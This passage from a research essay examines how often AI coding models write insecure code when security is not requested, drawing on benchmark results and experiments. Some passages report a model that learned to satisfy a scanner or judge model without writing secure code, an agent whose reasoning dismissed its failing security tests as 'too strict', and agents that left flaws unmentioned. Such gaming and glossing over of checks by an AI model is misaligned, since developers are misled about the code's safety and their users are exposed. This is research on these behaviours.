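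Others may intend to deal with security later. "That's what code review is for," said P9, and Bappy and colleagues argue that AI assistants generally move security from writing code to reviewing it. P12's session fits this well. Most of the others never reviewed their code for security, although they had little reason to in a short session with no real users.

That leaves override failures. The freelancers who reached the industry standard after one message are good candidates. Bappy's developers fit less easily, since they had been thinking deliberately about security for half an hour. The explanation covers them only if thinking about security in general doesn't carry over to a particular endpoint. That may well be right, since many participants in the 2014 experiment by Oliveira and colleagues failed to make a similar connection. But if researchers discount every cue that fails, no result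 could disprove the explanation, so they need a rule, set in advance, for which cues should work.

The three studies suggest that developers may ask an AI for security when the task itself requires it for a specific part of the code. The instruction "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely" was part of the task and specified what to secure. The announcement that security would count didn't specify this, and the interview wasn't part of the task. Developers also seem to take most of the wording of their requests from the task description. Some participants in the password study pasted the security instruction into ChatGPT, and five of the seven developers who mentioned security to Copilot were copying from the description. If developers usually write requests this way, their requests will mention security when the description does, regardless of what they know or have recently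 discussed. This also fits the simpler explanation of the earlier experiments, that people mostly attend to what they are asked to do. Because the idea comes from these results, they can't also be used to test it.

### Requests outside the laboratory

People who use AI for their own purposes seem to ask about security just as rarely. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined 48,391 real ChatGPT conversations that contained code, most of them with the older GPT-3.5. An automatic scanner flagged possible vulnerabilities in 1,562 of them, and only six follow-up messages asked about secure coding. Many of these people may have been doing homework or trying something out, with nothing for an attacker to steal.

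Developers who use AI agents often keep a file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of every session. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 open-source projects. In their analysis of the contents, 75.9% of files gave instructions about testing and 14.8% mentioned security.

A standing instruction takes almost no effort today, so developers with present bias should be willing to adopt one. Such instructions are rare, which suggests that present bias isn't the main reason requests leave out security. Some projects may not need one, and some developers may think the agent already handles security well enough.

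A further clue may be that developers keep extending these files through frequent, small additions, as Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found. They don't report what prompts each addition, but one likely prompt is a visible mistake by the agent. If the agent runs the wrong test command, an error appears within seconds and the developer adds a line to the file. But the form still works when the agent stores passwords in plain text, so nothing prompts the developer to add a line.

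## How often models write insecure code when security is not mentioned

If developers rarely ask for security, the safety of their code depends largely on *g*, which the first section defined as the chance that a model writes insecure code when it isn't asked for security. Researchers estimate *g* by giving models many programming tasks and checking the code they write. In the best-known early study, from 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. For recent models, estimates of the share of working code that is insecure range from about 15% to about 80%, and they vary more with the test than with the model.

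### Reading the code or attacking it

A static scanner searches source code for known insecure patterns without running it. This takes little effort, but a scanner can miss insecure code written in an unusual way and flag safe code that looks suspicious. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CodeQL, GitHub's scanner. One of CodeQL's rules looks for programs that carelessly check whether a web address belongs to a trusted site. The rule catches two careless checks, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a safe one.

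Such errors can change the result greatly. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the target weakness in 18% of samples, while people who read the same code found it in 74%.

The alternative is to run the program and attack it. For the registration form, a test could create a user and then check whether the database stores the password in readable form. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a successful attack demonstrates a flaw however the programmer wrote the code. A failed attack proves much less, because a different attack might have worked, so attack tests give only a minimum count of insecure programs.

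### Code that does nothing

If researchers count only successful attacks, a model can get a perfect security score by writing code that does nothing, such as a registration form that never saves anything and so can't leak a password. To avoid this, researchers can run functional and security tests on the same program and report the joint pass rate, the share of tasks on which the code passes both.

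Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. In 80 of them its code works, and in 50 it works and also resists the attacks.

- The joint pass rate is 50%.
- The gap between working code and code that is also secure is 80 − 50, or 30 percentage points.
- The insecure share of the working code is 30/80, or 37.5%.

The last figure is the closest to *g*, because developers usually throw away code that visibly fails. A newer model can also look better on some of the three measures and worse on others. If it writes 95 working programs, 62 of them secure, its joint pass rate is higher and its insecure share is lower (33/95, or 35%), but its gap has grown to 33 points.

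In one case that Peng and colleagues examined, testing function and security on different tasks had missed a loss of function. Other researchers had trained a small model, CodeLlama-7B, to write more secure code. In their separate tests, security improved and the model seemed to work as well as before. On Peng and colleagues' tasks, which test both at once, the share of programs that worked fell from 31% to 15%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 14% to 7%. The insecure share of the working programs barely changed, from 55% to 52%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether.

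### Short functions with a trap in them

Peng and colleagues' benchmark, CWEval, has 119 short tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 types of weakness. The model gets a function's name, its inputs and outputs, and a description of what the function should do. The description never mentions security, but every task involves something an attacker could exploit, such as redirecting visitors to an address a user has typed in. Peng and colleagues wrote a secure and an insecure solution for each task to make sure that both were possible and that the tests could distinguish between them.

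In their first results, GPT-4o's code worked in 81% of attempts, and it both worked and was secure in 50% of attempts. These figures nearly match those in the example above.

Santos de Moura and colleagues used the same tasks to test whether newer models do better. They compared 32 models from seven families, with three generations per family. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800. The table shows how much the gap between working and secure code changed from each family's first flagship model to its newest, when the model gets one attempt.

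| Family | First and newest flagship | Months between them | Change in gap (percentage points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | −17.5 | < .001 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | 16 | −9.4 | < .001 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | 5 | −5.6 | .023 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | 10 | −5.0 | .006 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | 11 | −4.6 | .024 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | 7 | −3.7 | .015 |
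| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | −2.7 | .486 |

No model family has closed the gap, which ranges among the newest flagships from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the joint pass rate rose in every family, so newer models write secure, working code more often. *Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, found improvement in GPT and Claude but none in Llama, the only family it covered with publicly downloadable weights. All five such families in the newer study improved.

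The share of Gemini programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose by about as much, so the gap between the two barely changed. That gap understates Google's improvement, because the insecure share of the working programs fell from 45% to about 30%, and this is the figure that matters to a developer who keeps whatever works. For OpenAI's flagship models, the insecure share of working programs fell from 38% to about 15%.

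### Upgrades that make things worse

The improvement has been uneven. OpenAI's models improved with GPT-5 in 2025, but the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is about three points wider than GPT-5's. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller and cheaper model, is less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that cause the most trouble overall.

Some newer models also make mistakes that older ones avoided. In one task, a program has to search a text for something the user supplies. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek tended to write a plain text search. The newest ones write code that treats the input as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns. This is more flexible, but an attacker can write a pattern that keeps the server busy for a very long time.

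Two weaknesses have hardly improved in any model family. One is log injection, in which a program copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge a log entry. The other is a similar mistake with the headers a web server sends to a browser. Both can be fixed in a single step, and GPT-5 did take that step in more than half of its working programs for the header task.

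Model size makes less difference than one might expect. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 comparisons between compact and flagship models from the same family, counting results for one attempt and for 50 attempts separately. They found no significant difference in 13 of them. In eight of the other nine, the compact model had the wider gap. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

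CWEval may overstate how secure newer models' code is. Its tasks were public before most of these models came out, so some of the models may have been trained on them. *MACGen* (2026) notes that each task also tests for only one way of triggering a vulnerability. In at least one respect, though, the tasks bias the results against the models. The Python version of a task about reading data files imports an unsafe loading function for the model to use, and about four in five working programs were insecure. The JavaScript version supplies a function that is safe by default, and none of the working programs were insecure.

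### Whole web applications

In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues had models write the complete server side of a web application. The benchmark has 392 tasks, one for each combination of 28 applications and 14 programming frameworks. The model gets a description of the application and a formal list of the requests it must answer. The researchers then run the finished application, send it ordinary requests to see whether it works, and attack it with exploits that security experts wrote in advance. Some exploits check how the application stores passwords. In the first results, the attacks succeeded against around half of the working applications.

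More recent results are better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) includes three runs of 28 tasks each in which the prompt didn't mention security. Of the 73 applications that worked, 51 withstood every attack, so 30% were insecure. The insecure share ranged from 25% to 35% across the runs, but with so few tasks that spread could easily be chance.

The true share is probably higher. When von Arx and colleagues had an AI system write new exploits for the original 28 applications, its exploits matched or outdid the experts'. They also used the system to create 40 new applications at three levels of difficulty, and the hardest group challenged even the best models they tested.

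### Real flaws at three levels of detail

The most demanding of these tests appeared in October 2026. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, started from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 came from public records of software flaws, and security experts modelled the other 35 on flaws in their own companies' Java applications. For each one, Wu and colleagues removed the vulnerable code from the project and gave an AI agent a description of what the missing code should do. They did this at three levels, which makes 450 tasks:

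- **Function:** The agent fills in the missing functions, and the rest of the file stays in place. The original code had a median of 94 lines.
- **File:** The agent rewrites every file that contained the flaw, with a median of 480 lines.
- **Repository:** The agent rebuilds a large part of the project, and sometimes all of it, with a median of 2,480 lines. The description is also the least detailed.

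In one task, six agents each had to rebuild a service that connects storage to a server by running the system command `mount` on a path saved by a user. The description specified the command but not how to start it. If the program hands the whole command to a shell as a line of text, a user can save a path like `/data; echo hello`, and the shell will also run `echo hello`. Passing the path as a separate argument prevents this. All six versions passed the functional tests, but only four kept the path separate, while the other two used the shell.

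Wu and colleagues checked their tests unusually carefully. The vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code had to pass both. They also added the repair to the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how it runs, and rejected any security test that this code passed. They then tested projects with the code still missing, which should have failed both sets of tests. In eight of 762 candidate tasks, the project passed at least one set, mostly because the service couldn't start and so couldn't be attacked. They dropped the vulnerabilities involved.

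Six agents then tried each task once, at their highest reasoning setting and without internet access.

| Model | Works | Passes security tests | Passes both | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 25.8% | 24.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 75.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 75.5% |
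| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 19.3% | 18.0% | 75.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 18.2% | 16.4% | 82.0% |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are nearly tied, at 113 and 111 tasks. The ability to write working code is a poor predictor of security here. Kimi-K3 wrote the most working programs and had the largest insecure share, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote far fewer working programs than GLM-5.3 but had the same insecure share.

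The results also depend on the type of flaw. Across all six agents, the joint pass rate was 34% for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and 18% for access control (rules about who may do what). It was below 3% for flaws that reveal data a program should withhold and for flaws that let an attacker choose which address or file a server fetches. On 252 of the 450 tasks, no agent passed both sets of tests, and all six passed both on only 19.

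### More code, but not less security

Wu and colleagues made some tasks large partly to test whether agents overlook security when there is more functional work to do. The table gives the joint pass rate at each level, with the share of working code in brackets.

| Model | Function | File | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% (93.3%) | 26.7% (91.3%) | 26.7% (88.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% (94.0%) | 23.3% (88.7%) | 30.7% (84.7%) |
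| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.7% (96.7%) | 22.0% (90.7%) | 21.3% (80.7%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 24.7% (94.7%) | 17.3% (88.7%) | 22.0% (78.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.7% (84.0%) | 15.3% (75.3%) | 16.0% (61.3%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.0% (96.7%) | 12.0% (92.0%) | 19.3% (85.3%) |

From function-level to repository-level tasks, the joint pass rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and slightly for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although Wu and colleagues describe it as flat or rising for every model. These three models also produced less working code on the larger tasks. Among working programs, the secure share rose for five of the six models. It went from 21% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and stayed at about 27% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

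So larger jobs did not generally make the agents less careful. But the levels differ in more than size. An agent filling a gap in an existing file has to fit the code around it, while one rebuilding a project can organise the code freely.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that success against a flaw at one level rarely carries over to the other two, which seems too pessimistic. Their reason is that even Claude Fable 5 passed at all three levels for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities. But their counts imply that when the model passed at one level, it also passed at another given level about 65% of the time, compared with 25% of the time across all tasks. The model therefore handles some flaws fairly reliably and others hardly ever, and its average pass rate hides this difference.

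### One model, 15% or 72%

About 15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's code is insecure on CWEval and 72% on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often it writes insecure code in ordinary use.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Peng and colleagues kept theirs short and simple. Every task in the newer benchmark comes from code in which someone had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured flaws that were in large projects and had taken a lot of code to fix. The model's joint pass rate still rose to 46% when the prompt asked for security, so the tasks weren't simply too hard for it.

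The newer benchmark is also stricter, because code must pass every security test for a task, and tasks have about seven on average. If a program had an 85% chance of passing each test and the tests were independent, it would pass all seven only 32% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the tests for one task mostly target the same flaw.

Every task in both benchmarks involves a security decision, but many everyday requests, such as changing the colour of a button, do not. If one in three requests involved a security decision and a model got 30% of those wrong, 10% of its programs would be insecure. The choice of tasks therefore makes models look worse than they would in everyday work, although the limits of attack tests have the opposite effect. Estimating the overall rate of insecure code from these results also requires knowing what people ask models to write.

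### People, projects and damage

None of these benchmarks measures how human developers would do on the same tasks. The original code behind the Last Secure Code Benchmark would score zero, but only because Wu and colleagues chose it for its flaws. The password studies suggest that people would not do well, since few freelancers hashed the passwords without being asked. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give developers the same descriptions, with no AI help and no mention of security, and run the same hidden tests on their code. Without that comparison, a high share of insecure code from models doesn't show that they write it more often than people do.

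The benchmarks also measure code before anyone has reviewed or deployed it. A reviewer may catch a flaw, or a firewall may block the attack. But real projects often already contain insecure code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found that agents write secure code less often when similar code elsewhere in the project is insecure. This was true even of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are newer than any model in the two October studies.

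A joint pass rate treats all flaws alike. For LocalAI, a program for running AI models, all six agents wrote code that let a user read any file on the server, including its list of user accounts. Each counts as one failure, the same as a program that lets an attacker forge a log entry. Two models with the same joint pass rate could therefore expose their users to very different amounts of harm.

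## Why a model with no deadline still omits security

Premise 4 of the transfer argument is that the conditions behind insecure human code also apply to the model. Those conditions are several pressures, most of which a model lacks, but the way people train or run a model can sometimes lead to the same insecure code.

| Pressure on a developer | In a model | What could produce similar code |
|---|---|---|
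| Deadline | None, unless somebody sets a limit | Caps on turns or on tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes |
| Effort | Computing costs, which somebody else pays | Training or settings that favour short answers |
| Fatigue | None | Worse output late in a long task |
| Discounting of later harm | No later self to protect | Training that scores code before anyone could attack it |
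| Losses that fall on others | No losses of its own | A training reward that ignores users' losses |
| Years without a breach | No career, but a great many training tasks | Tests that never include an attack |

The Last Secure Code Benchmark found that larger jobs did not generally make agents' working code less secure, which is some evidence against the counterpart to fatigue. The last row is the closest parallel. A developer who has shipped 50 forms without a breach underestimates the risk because that sample is misleading. If no test in a model's training ever attacks the code, the model's sample contains no breaches, however many tasks it trains on. But the model may not have a wrong belief about the risk, as the developer does. Its training may never have distinguished the secure program from the insecure one.

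### Five possible causes

If the pressures on human programmers don't explain a model's insecure defaults, at least five other explanations might, and each makes a prediction that could fail.

| Cause | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure examples in training data | A model trained on cleaner code writes more secure code | Mostly inferred |
| A request that leaves security unstated | Adding a sentence about security helps, with everything else unchanged | Direct |
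| Training rewards for passing functional tests | Rewarding security as well makes unprompted code more secure | Direct in small models, inferred for the leading ones |
| Imitation of surrounding code | Changing the nearby code changes the security of the new code | Direct |
| Lack of ability | The model fails even when asked for security, and can't find the flaw afterwards | Direct, but true only of some flaws and models |

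These causes can also combine. A model might learn to store data in plain text from public code, keep doing this because the code passes its training tests, and then default to it when a request doesn't mention security.

### Copying from the rest of the project

Of these causes, imitation has the best evidence. In a November 2026 study, Sun and colleagues took 20 known memory errors from five open-source C and C++ projects. They removed the code around each error and asked an agent to fill the gap from a short description that didn't mention the flaw.

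Each project also contained similar code elsewhere. The researchers made two versions of each project, with and without the necessary safety check in that code, and kept the task the same. Each agent attempted the task five times in each version. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw didn't crash it.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it wasn't. This 49-point drop was the largest among the five models, which also included GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The average drop was 35 percentage points and the smallest was 25. Compiling is a weak test of whether code works, but that affects both versions equally, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

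A second experiment used 96 web application tasks, with 24 applications each written in four programming frameworks. The agents added each new application to a project containing up to five finished ones that it didn't need. Compared with an empty project, insecure existing applications lowered the joint pass rate by an average of 3.4 points across the three agents tested, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was probably smaller than in the C and C++ projects because the agents could do the job without reading the other code.

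The agents mostly picked up particular patterns from the insecure code around them, rather than becoming careless in general, as developers can in a messy project. When the surrounding code had only flaws that couldn't occur in the new application, the new application's security changed little and in no consistent direction.

How much the agents copied depended on their instructions. When the prompt told them to follow the project's style, the gap between the two versions of the C and C++ projects grew to between 39 and 55 points. With a warning not to copy bugs, or a general security reminder, the gap was 11 to 32 points. In the web applications, the warning about bugs also reduced the benefit of nearby secure code. It seems to have made the agents rely less on all existing code rather than helped them tell good code from bad.

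Imitating nearby code can't explain every insecure default. If a developer asks for a registration form in an empty folder, there is no `save_user` line to copy.

### What the request leaves out

Security reminders provide direct evidence about the second cause. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents on all 450 tasks with one added sentence asking for secure code. The joint pass rate rose by 21.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.9 for GLM-5.3 and 15.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, but only about one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

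GPT-5.6 Sol originally failed 75.3% of the tasks, and its gain equals 29% of those failures. This is a rough lower limit on the share of failures a better request could have prevented, because a more specific sentence might have prevented more. The same calculation gives about 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Vague requests also seem to make generated code less secure. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models introduced vulnerabilities more often as requests became less clear, complete and consistent. Vagueness is a somewhat different cause from leaving security out of a request, since it can lead to faults of every kind, and even a clear request can fail to mention security.

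In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, agents had to write a service that imports an archive of files in YAML, a text format for data. Kimi-K3 read 11 other files, wrote 207 lines and created its own tests. It then found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives and expanded its tests from 27 checks to 33. The finished service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The service used a default YAML loader that lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates, which an attacker can exploit.

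Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader for the same task. The specification didn't mention the danger to any of the models, so its wording can't fully explain the difference. Something about the models, presumably their training, determined which loader they used when the specification left the choice open.

Security experts also read 20 of each model's failed attempts and found that Kimi-K3 tended to treat the specification as a complete list of what to do. When its own tests turned up a security problem, its reasoning sometimes dismissed the test as "too strict". This resembles how people in the Wason selection task used logic to defend a wrong choice of cards. It is also hard to explain by missing cues alone, because a failing security test is a very specific cue.

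### Finding the flaw afterwards

If models were unable to write secure code, they should also struggle to find the flaws in their own code. Sun and colleagues tested this with GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When an agent had written vulnerable code in the C and C++ experiment, they asked it in the same conversation to review the code for bugs, without mentioning security.

| Model | Identified the specific flaw | Said it had followed similarly flawed code |
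|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% |
| GLM 5.3 | 70% | 76% |

The last column comes from a separate continuation in which the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. An explanation given afterwards isn't reliable evidence of a cause, but this one agrees with the experiment, in which the researchers changed the nearby code and measured the effect.

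So GPT-6 Astra could usually find the flaw when asked to look, but it hadn't avoided it while writing the code. None of its final messages about vulnerable code warned of the problem unprompted, compared with 12% of Claude Opus 5.5's. In discussing cybersecurity benchmarks, Sun and colleagues similarly distinguish models' much-improved ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities from the security of the code those models write.

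This pattern looks a lot like an override failure, but there are two reasons for caution. The researchers asked only about flawed code, so the figures don't show how often an agent would report a bug in sound code. Recognising that a check is missing is also easier than thinking to include it, for people as well as models.

Other work supports this. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models can identify vulnerabilities in their own code, and that one model added a comment calling its code "HIGHLY insecure in a real application". *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found signals inside models that often marked code as insecure while the models were writing it. It describes the models as "aware" of the flaws, which is a strong word because a signal that researchers can detect may have little influence on what the model writes next.

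Some failures do look like knowledge gaps. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked QwQ 32B, an older model with freely available weights, for a function that greets a user by name on a web page. A user could enter code as their name, and the page would run it. When asked for secure code, the model did consider security in its reasoning, but it only stripped spaces from the name. It needed to convert the characters that a browser would read as code. As with Ben in the earlier example, the reminder worked as a cue but was not enough.

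A third group of failures comes from missing information. Even with the reminder, Wu and colleagues' agents hardly ever stopped a program from revealing data it should withhold or a server from fetching addresses it shouldn't. A missing memory check is visible in the code, but the hospital's rules determine which patient details a receptionist may see. An expert who didn't know those rules could also get this wrong, although a careful one would ask.

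### Habits from public code

Models learn to program partly from public code, and much of that code is insecure. This is probably the most familiar explanation for insecure AI code, but it is hard to test because few people can afford to train a large model twice, with and without the insecure code.

The expert readings in Wu and colleagues' study provide fairly direct evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more than any other model. But the tasks came largely from public projects, so they were unusually likely to bring out memorised code, unlike a request for a new registration form, which has no single original.

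Memory alone also doesn't determine what a model writes. In 64% of attempts in Sun and colleagues' experiment, GLM 5.3's reasoning included a claim to recall the original code, though nobody could check how accurately. Any such memory was the same for both versions of a project, yet the model's results still depended on the nearby code.

*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compares AI-written and human-written infrastructure code, which tells a cloud provider what servers, storage and permissions to set up. Shaw ran the same three scanners on 1,196 files from 12 model configurations and on 634 human-written templates. Among files of similar size, the models' code had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many warnings per component as the human code. Because models from six companies fell within this narrow range, Shaw suspects a common source in their training data, most plausibly public code with permissive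 settings.

However, the companies' models have other things in common, such as training against functional tests. The size of the gap is also puzzling, because a model that simply reproduced typical public code should be about as insecure as that code, not three times worse. The human templates may have been better than typical, since they came from three collections of reference and production-style infrastructure. The requests may also have made the models look worse, because 52 of the 100 asked for something insecure, such as an open port for remote logins. Without those requests, every model still did worse than the human templates, but the range was wider, from about 2.4 to 3.9 times.

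A better test would be to train two small models on the same code, but with the insecure examples repaired for one of them. If public code is the main cause, the model trained on the repaired code should write far fewer insecure defaults when the request doesn't mention security.

### Rewards for code that passes

After learning from existing text, many models go through reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, a computer tests them, and training makes the kinds of output that score well more likely. A simple reward would be

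*R* = *F* + λ*S*,

where *F* is the share of functional tests that the program passes, *S* is the share of security tests and λ is the weight given to security.

If λ is zero, a registration form that stores passwords in plain text earns the same reward as one that hashes them, provided both work. The secure form might even earn slightly less, because hashing adds a step that the model can get wrong. Suppose the model gets the login comparison wrong 3% of the time with hashing and 1% without it. If a working login earns 1 and a broken one earns 0, the average rewards are 0.97 and 0.99. Over many rounds, training would slightly favour plain text, although nobody intended to discourage hashing.

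There is good evidence that small models respond to a reward for security. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Part of its reward came from a second model that judged whether the code was vulnerable. The share of secure code rose from 47.6% to 54.0%. Without the security part of the reward, the same training raised it only to 48.1%.

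That result shows that the model wrote more secure code when training rewarded security. It doesn't show that rewarding functionality makes a model's code less secure, partly because the other rewards didn't come from functional tests. They mainly measured whether the new code was similar in length and structure to the model's earlier code.

The type of security reward also matters. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) combined unit tests, which check small parts of a program, with several kinds of security score. When the score came from a static scanner or from a model that judges code, a three-billion-parameter model kept earning higher rewards, but its joint pass rate on new tasks eventually fell. It had apparently learned to satisfy the judge rather than write secure code.

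Functional tests don't catch every functional error. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions that developers had used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case that the task description mentioned. If tests miss behaviour that the task describes, they will surely also miss security requirements that the description leaves out.

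Incomplete tests don't always do obvious damage, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training with about three tests per task against training with roughly a hundred. With the weaker tests, wrong programs that passed didn't become more common during training, and both versions of the model improved. The experiment wasn't about security, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model will inevitably learn to exploit whatever its tests leave out.

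For the leading models, then, the link between functional rewards and insecure defaults is still an inference, which Wu and colleagues suggest only as a possibility. They observe that agents often include the checks that good programmers write anyway, such as whether a value fits in its buffer, but rarely include ones that require thinking about an attacker. Training on functional tests would explain this pattern, but so would training on public code, which presumably contains far more of the first kind of check.

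### Limits, effort and threats

Someone defending premise 4 could object that models do work under pressure. Companies limit how many tokens or turns a model may use, training rewards it for finishing, and some users write impatient prompts. If these pressures work like a deadline, easing them should make the code more secure.

Wu and colleagues gave their agents up to 500 turns and the highest available reasoning effort, but most of the agents' working code was insecure. Claude Fable 5 completed the most tasks securely and used the fewest turns. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many turns and completed fewer tasks securely. Models differ in too many ways for that comparison to mean much on its own, but within a single model, secure solutions generally took about as many turns as insecure ones. Only Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 took noticeably longer on their secure solutions,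 and only when rebuilding large parts of a project.

Those agents could use any number of turns within the limit, so the results don't show what would happen if someone made them work longer. Shaw came closer to testing the effect of effort by running Claude Opus 4.6 normally, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with its extended thinking feature, which lets the model produce reasoning before it answers.

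| Change | Warnings per component, simple tasks | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to step-by-step instruction | −1.3% | .238 |
| Normal to extended thinking | −13.2% | .012 |
| Step-by-step instruction to extended thinking | −12.0% | .0013 |

Extended thinking probably helped a little. The reductions on complex tasks were similar to those on the other tasks, but with about half as many comparisons they weren't statistically significant. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort had no significant effect on either type of task. The extended thinking runs also used a different randomness setting, as the company requires, which could have affected the results.

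The model hardly used the extra capacity. On simple tasks, the median answer was 886 tokens long, with 29 tokens of reasoning. On complex tasks, it was about 18,500 tokens, with 151 of reasoning. Shaw's result is therefore weak evidence about whether long reasoning helps. It mainly shows that these tasks rarely prompted long reasoning, and that a larger allowance doesn't by itself make a model think about security.

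The wording of the prompt is the other possible source of pressure. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks different introductions, based on psychological research into how people persuade each other at work. In the "pressure" version, they told the model that it had to complete the task, that the user would be watching, and that there would be "very negative consequences" if the work fell short of the highest standard.

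On 1,055 short programming puzzles, five models with downloadable weights gave fewer correct answers when the request was worded to apply pressure than when it was neutral, and a static scanner gave more low-severity security warnings about their code. Both effects were small. On 485 tasks from real software projects, the wording had no detectable effect on correctness or security warnings.

This is weak evidence that a model reacts to urgency as a hurried developer would. Programming puzzles rarely involve passwords or untrusted users, and low-severity warnings can flag code that is often harmless, such as an `assert` statement. The paper describes its prompts as urgent, but they contained threats and supervision and no deadline. All five models were much older than the leading ones of late 2026. A better experiment would give current agents tasks with real security decisions and compare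 "I need this in ten minutes" with "take as long as you need".

Even a clear effect would need careful interpretation. A deadline gives a developer less time to check the code, but the word "urgent" in a prompt does not reduce the number of tokens available to a model. Deaconu and colleagues suggest that threatening language tends to accompany a certain style of answer in the text that models learn from.

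### Does "System 1" explain anything?

Type 1 processing, formerly called System 1, may not explain why a model writes insecure code. Some studies have found human-like errors in language models. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that as OpenAI's early models grew, they increasingly gave the intuitive wrong answers to problems like the bat and the ball. But the ChatGPT models that followed mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers prevented them from writing out their reasoning.

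So the human-like mistake was specific to particular models and not a general feature of quick answers. The later models may have seen many such puzzles during training, in which case their correct answers aren't evidence of reflection either. These tests were designed to measure differences between people, and it isn't clear what they measure in a model. A model that avoids the ten-cent answer may also still write code that stores passwords in plain text.

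According to Wang and colleagues, earlier benchmarks found that reasoning models wrote vulnerable code about as often as other models when nobody mentioned security. This casts doubt on the label's usefulness, because its obvious prediction is that models that reason before answering should write much more secure code. Kimi-K3 read files, planned, tested and revised its import service, which is as close to Type 2 processing as a model is likely to get, but the service was still open to attack.

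Wang and colleagues tested whether what a model reasons about matters more than how much it reasons. They collected 1,327 ordinary programming problems that involved some security risk. For each problem, they instructed DeepSeek R1 to list the possible weaknesses, write the code and check it against the list. They then trained QwQ 32B on this reasoning and code, but left out the instructions so that it would learn to reason this way without being told.

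After the training, the joint pass rate on Peng and colleagues' short tasks rose from 48.2% to 62.2%, even though the requests didn't mention security. QwQ 32B was already a reasoning model, but now nearly all of its reasoning on these tasks included security. When the researchers trained it only on weaknesses that let an attacker slip commands into a program's input, it also did nine or ten points better on memory errors. This suggests that it learned a general habit of looking for flaws, though it may also have picked up some new facts from the other model's solutions it was trained on.

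The distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 processing adds little here. The developer who spent an afternoon deciding how to treat duplicate email addresses was also deliberating, but not about password storage. The part of the psychological account that still helps in both cases is the cue, because it concerns what the thinking is about, which seems to matter much more than how fast the thinking goes.

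### Unlimited time and no cue

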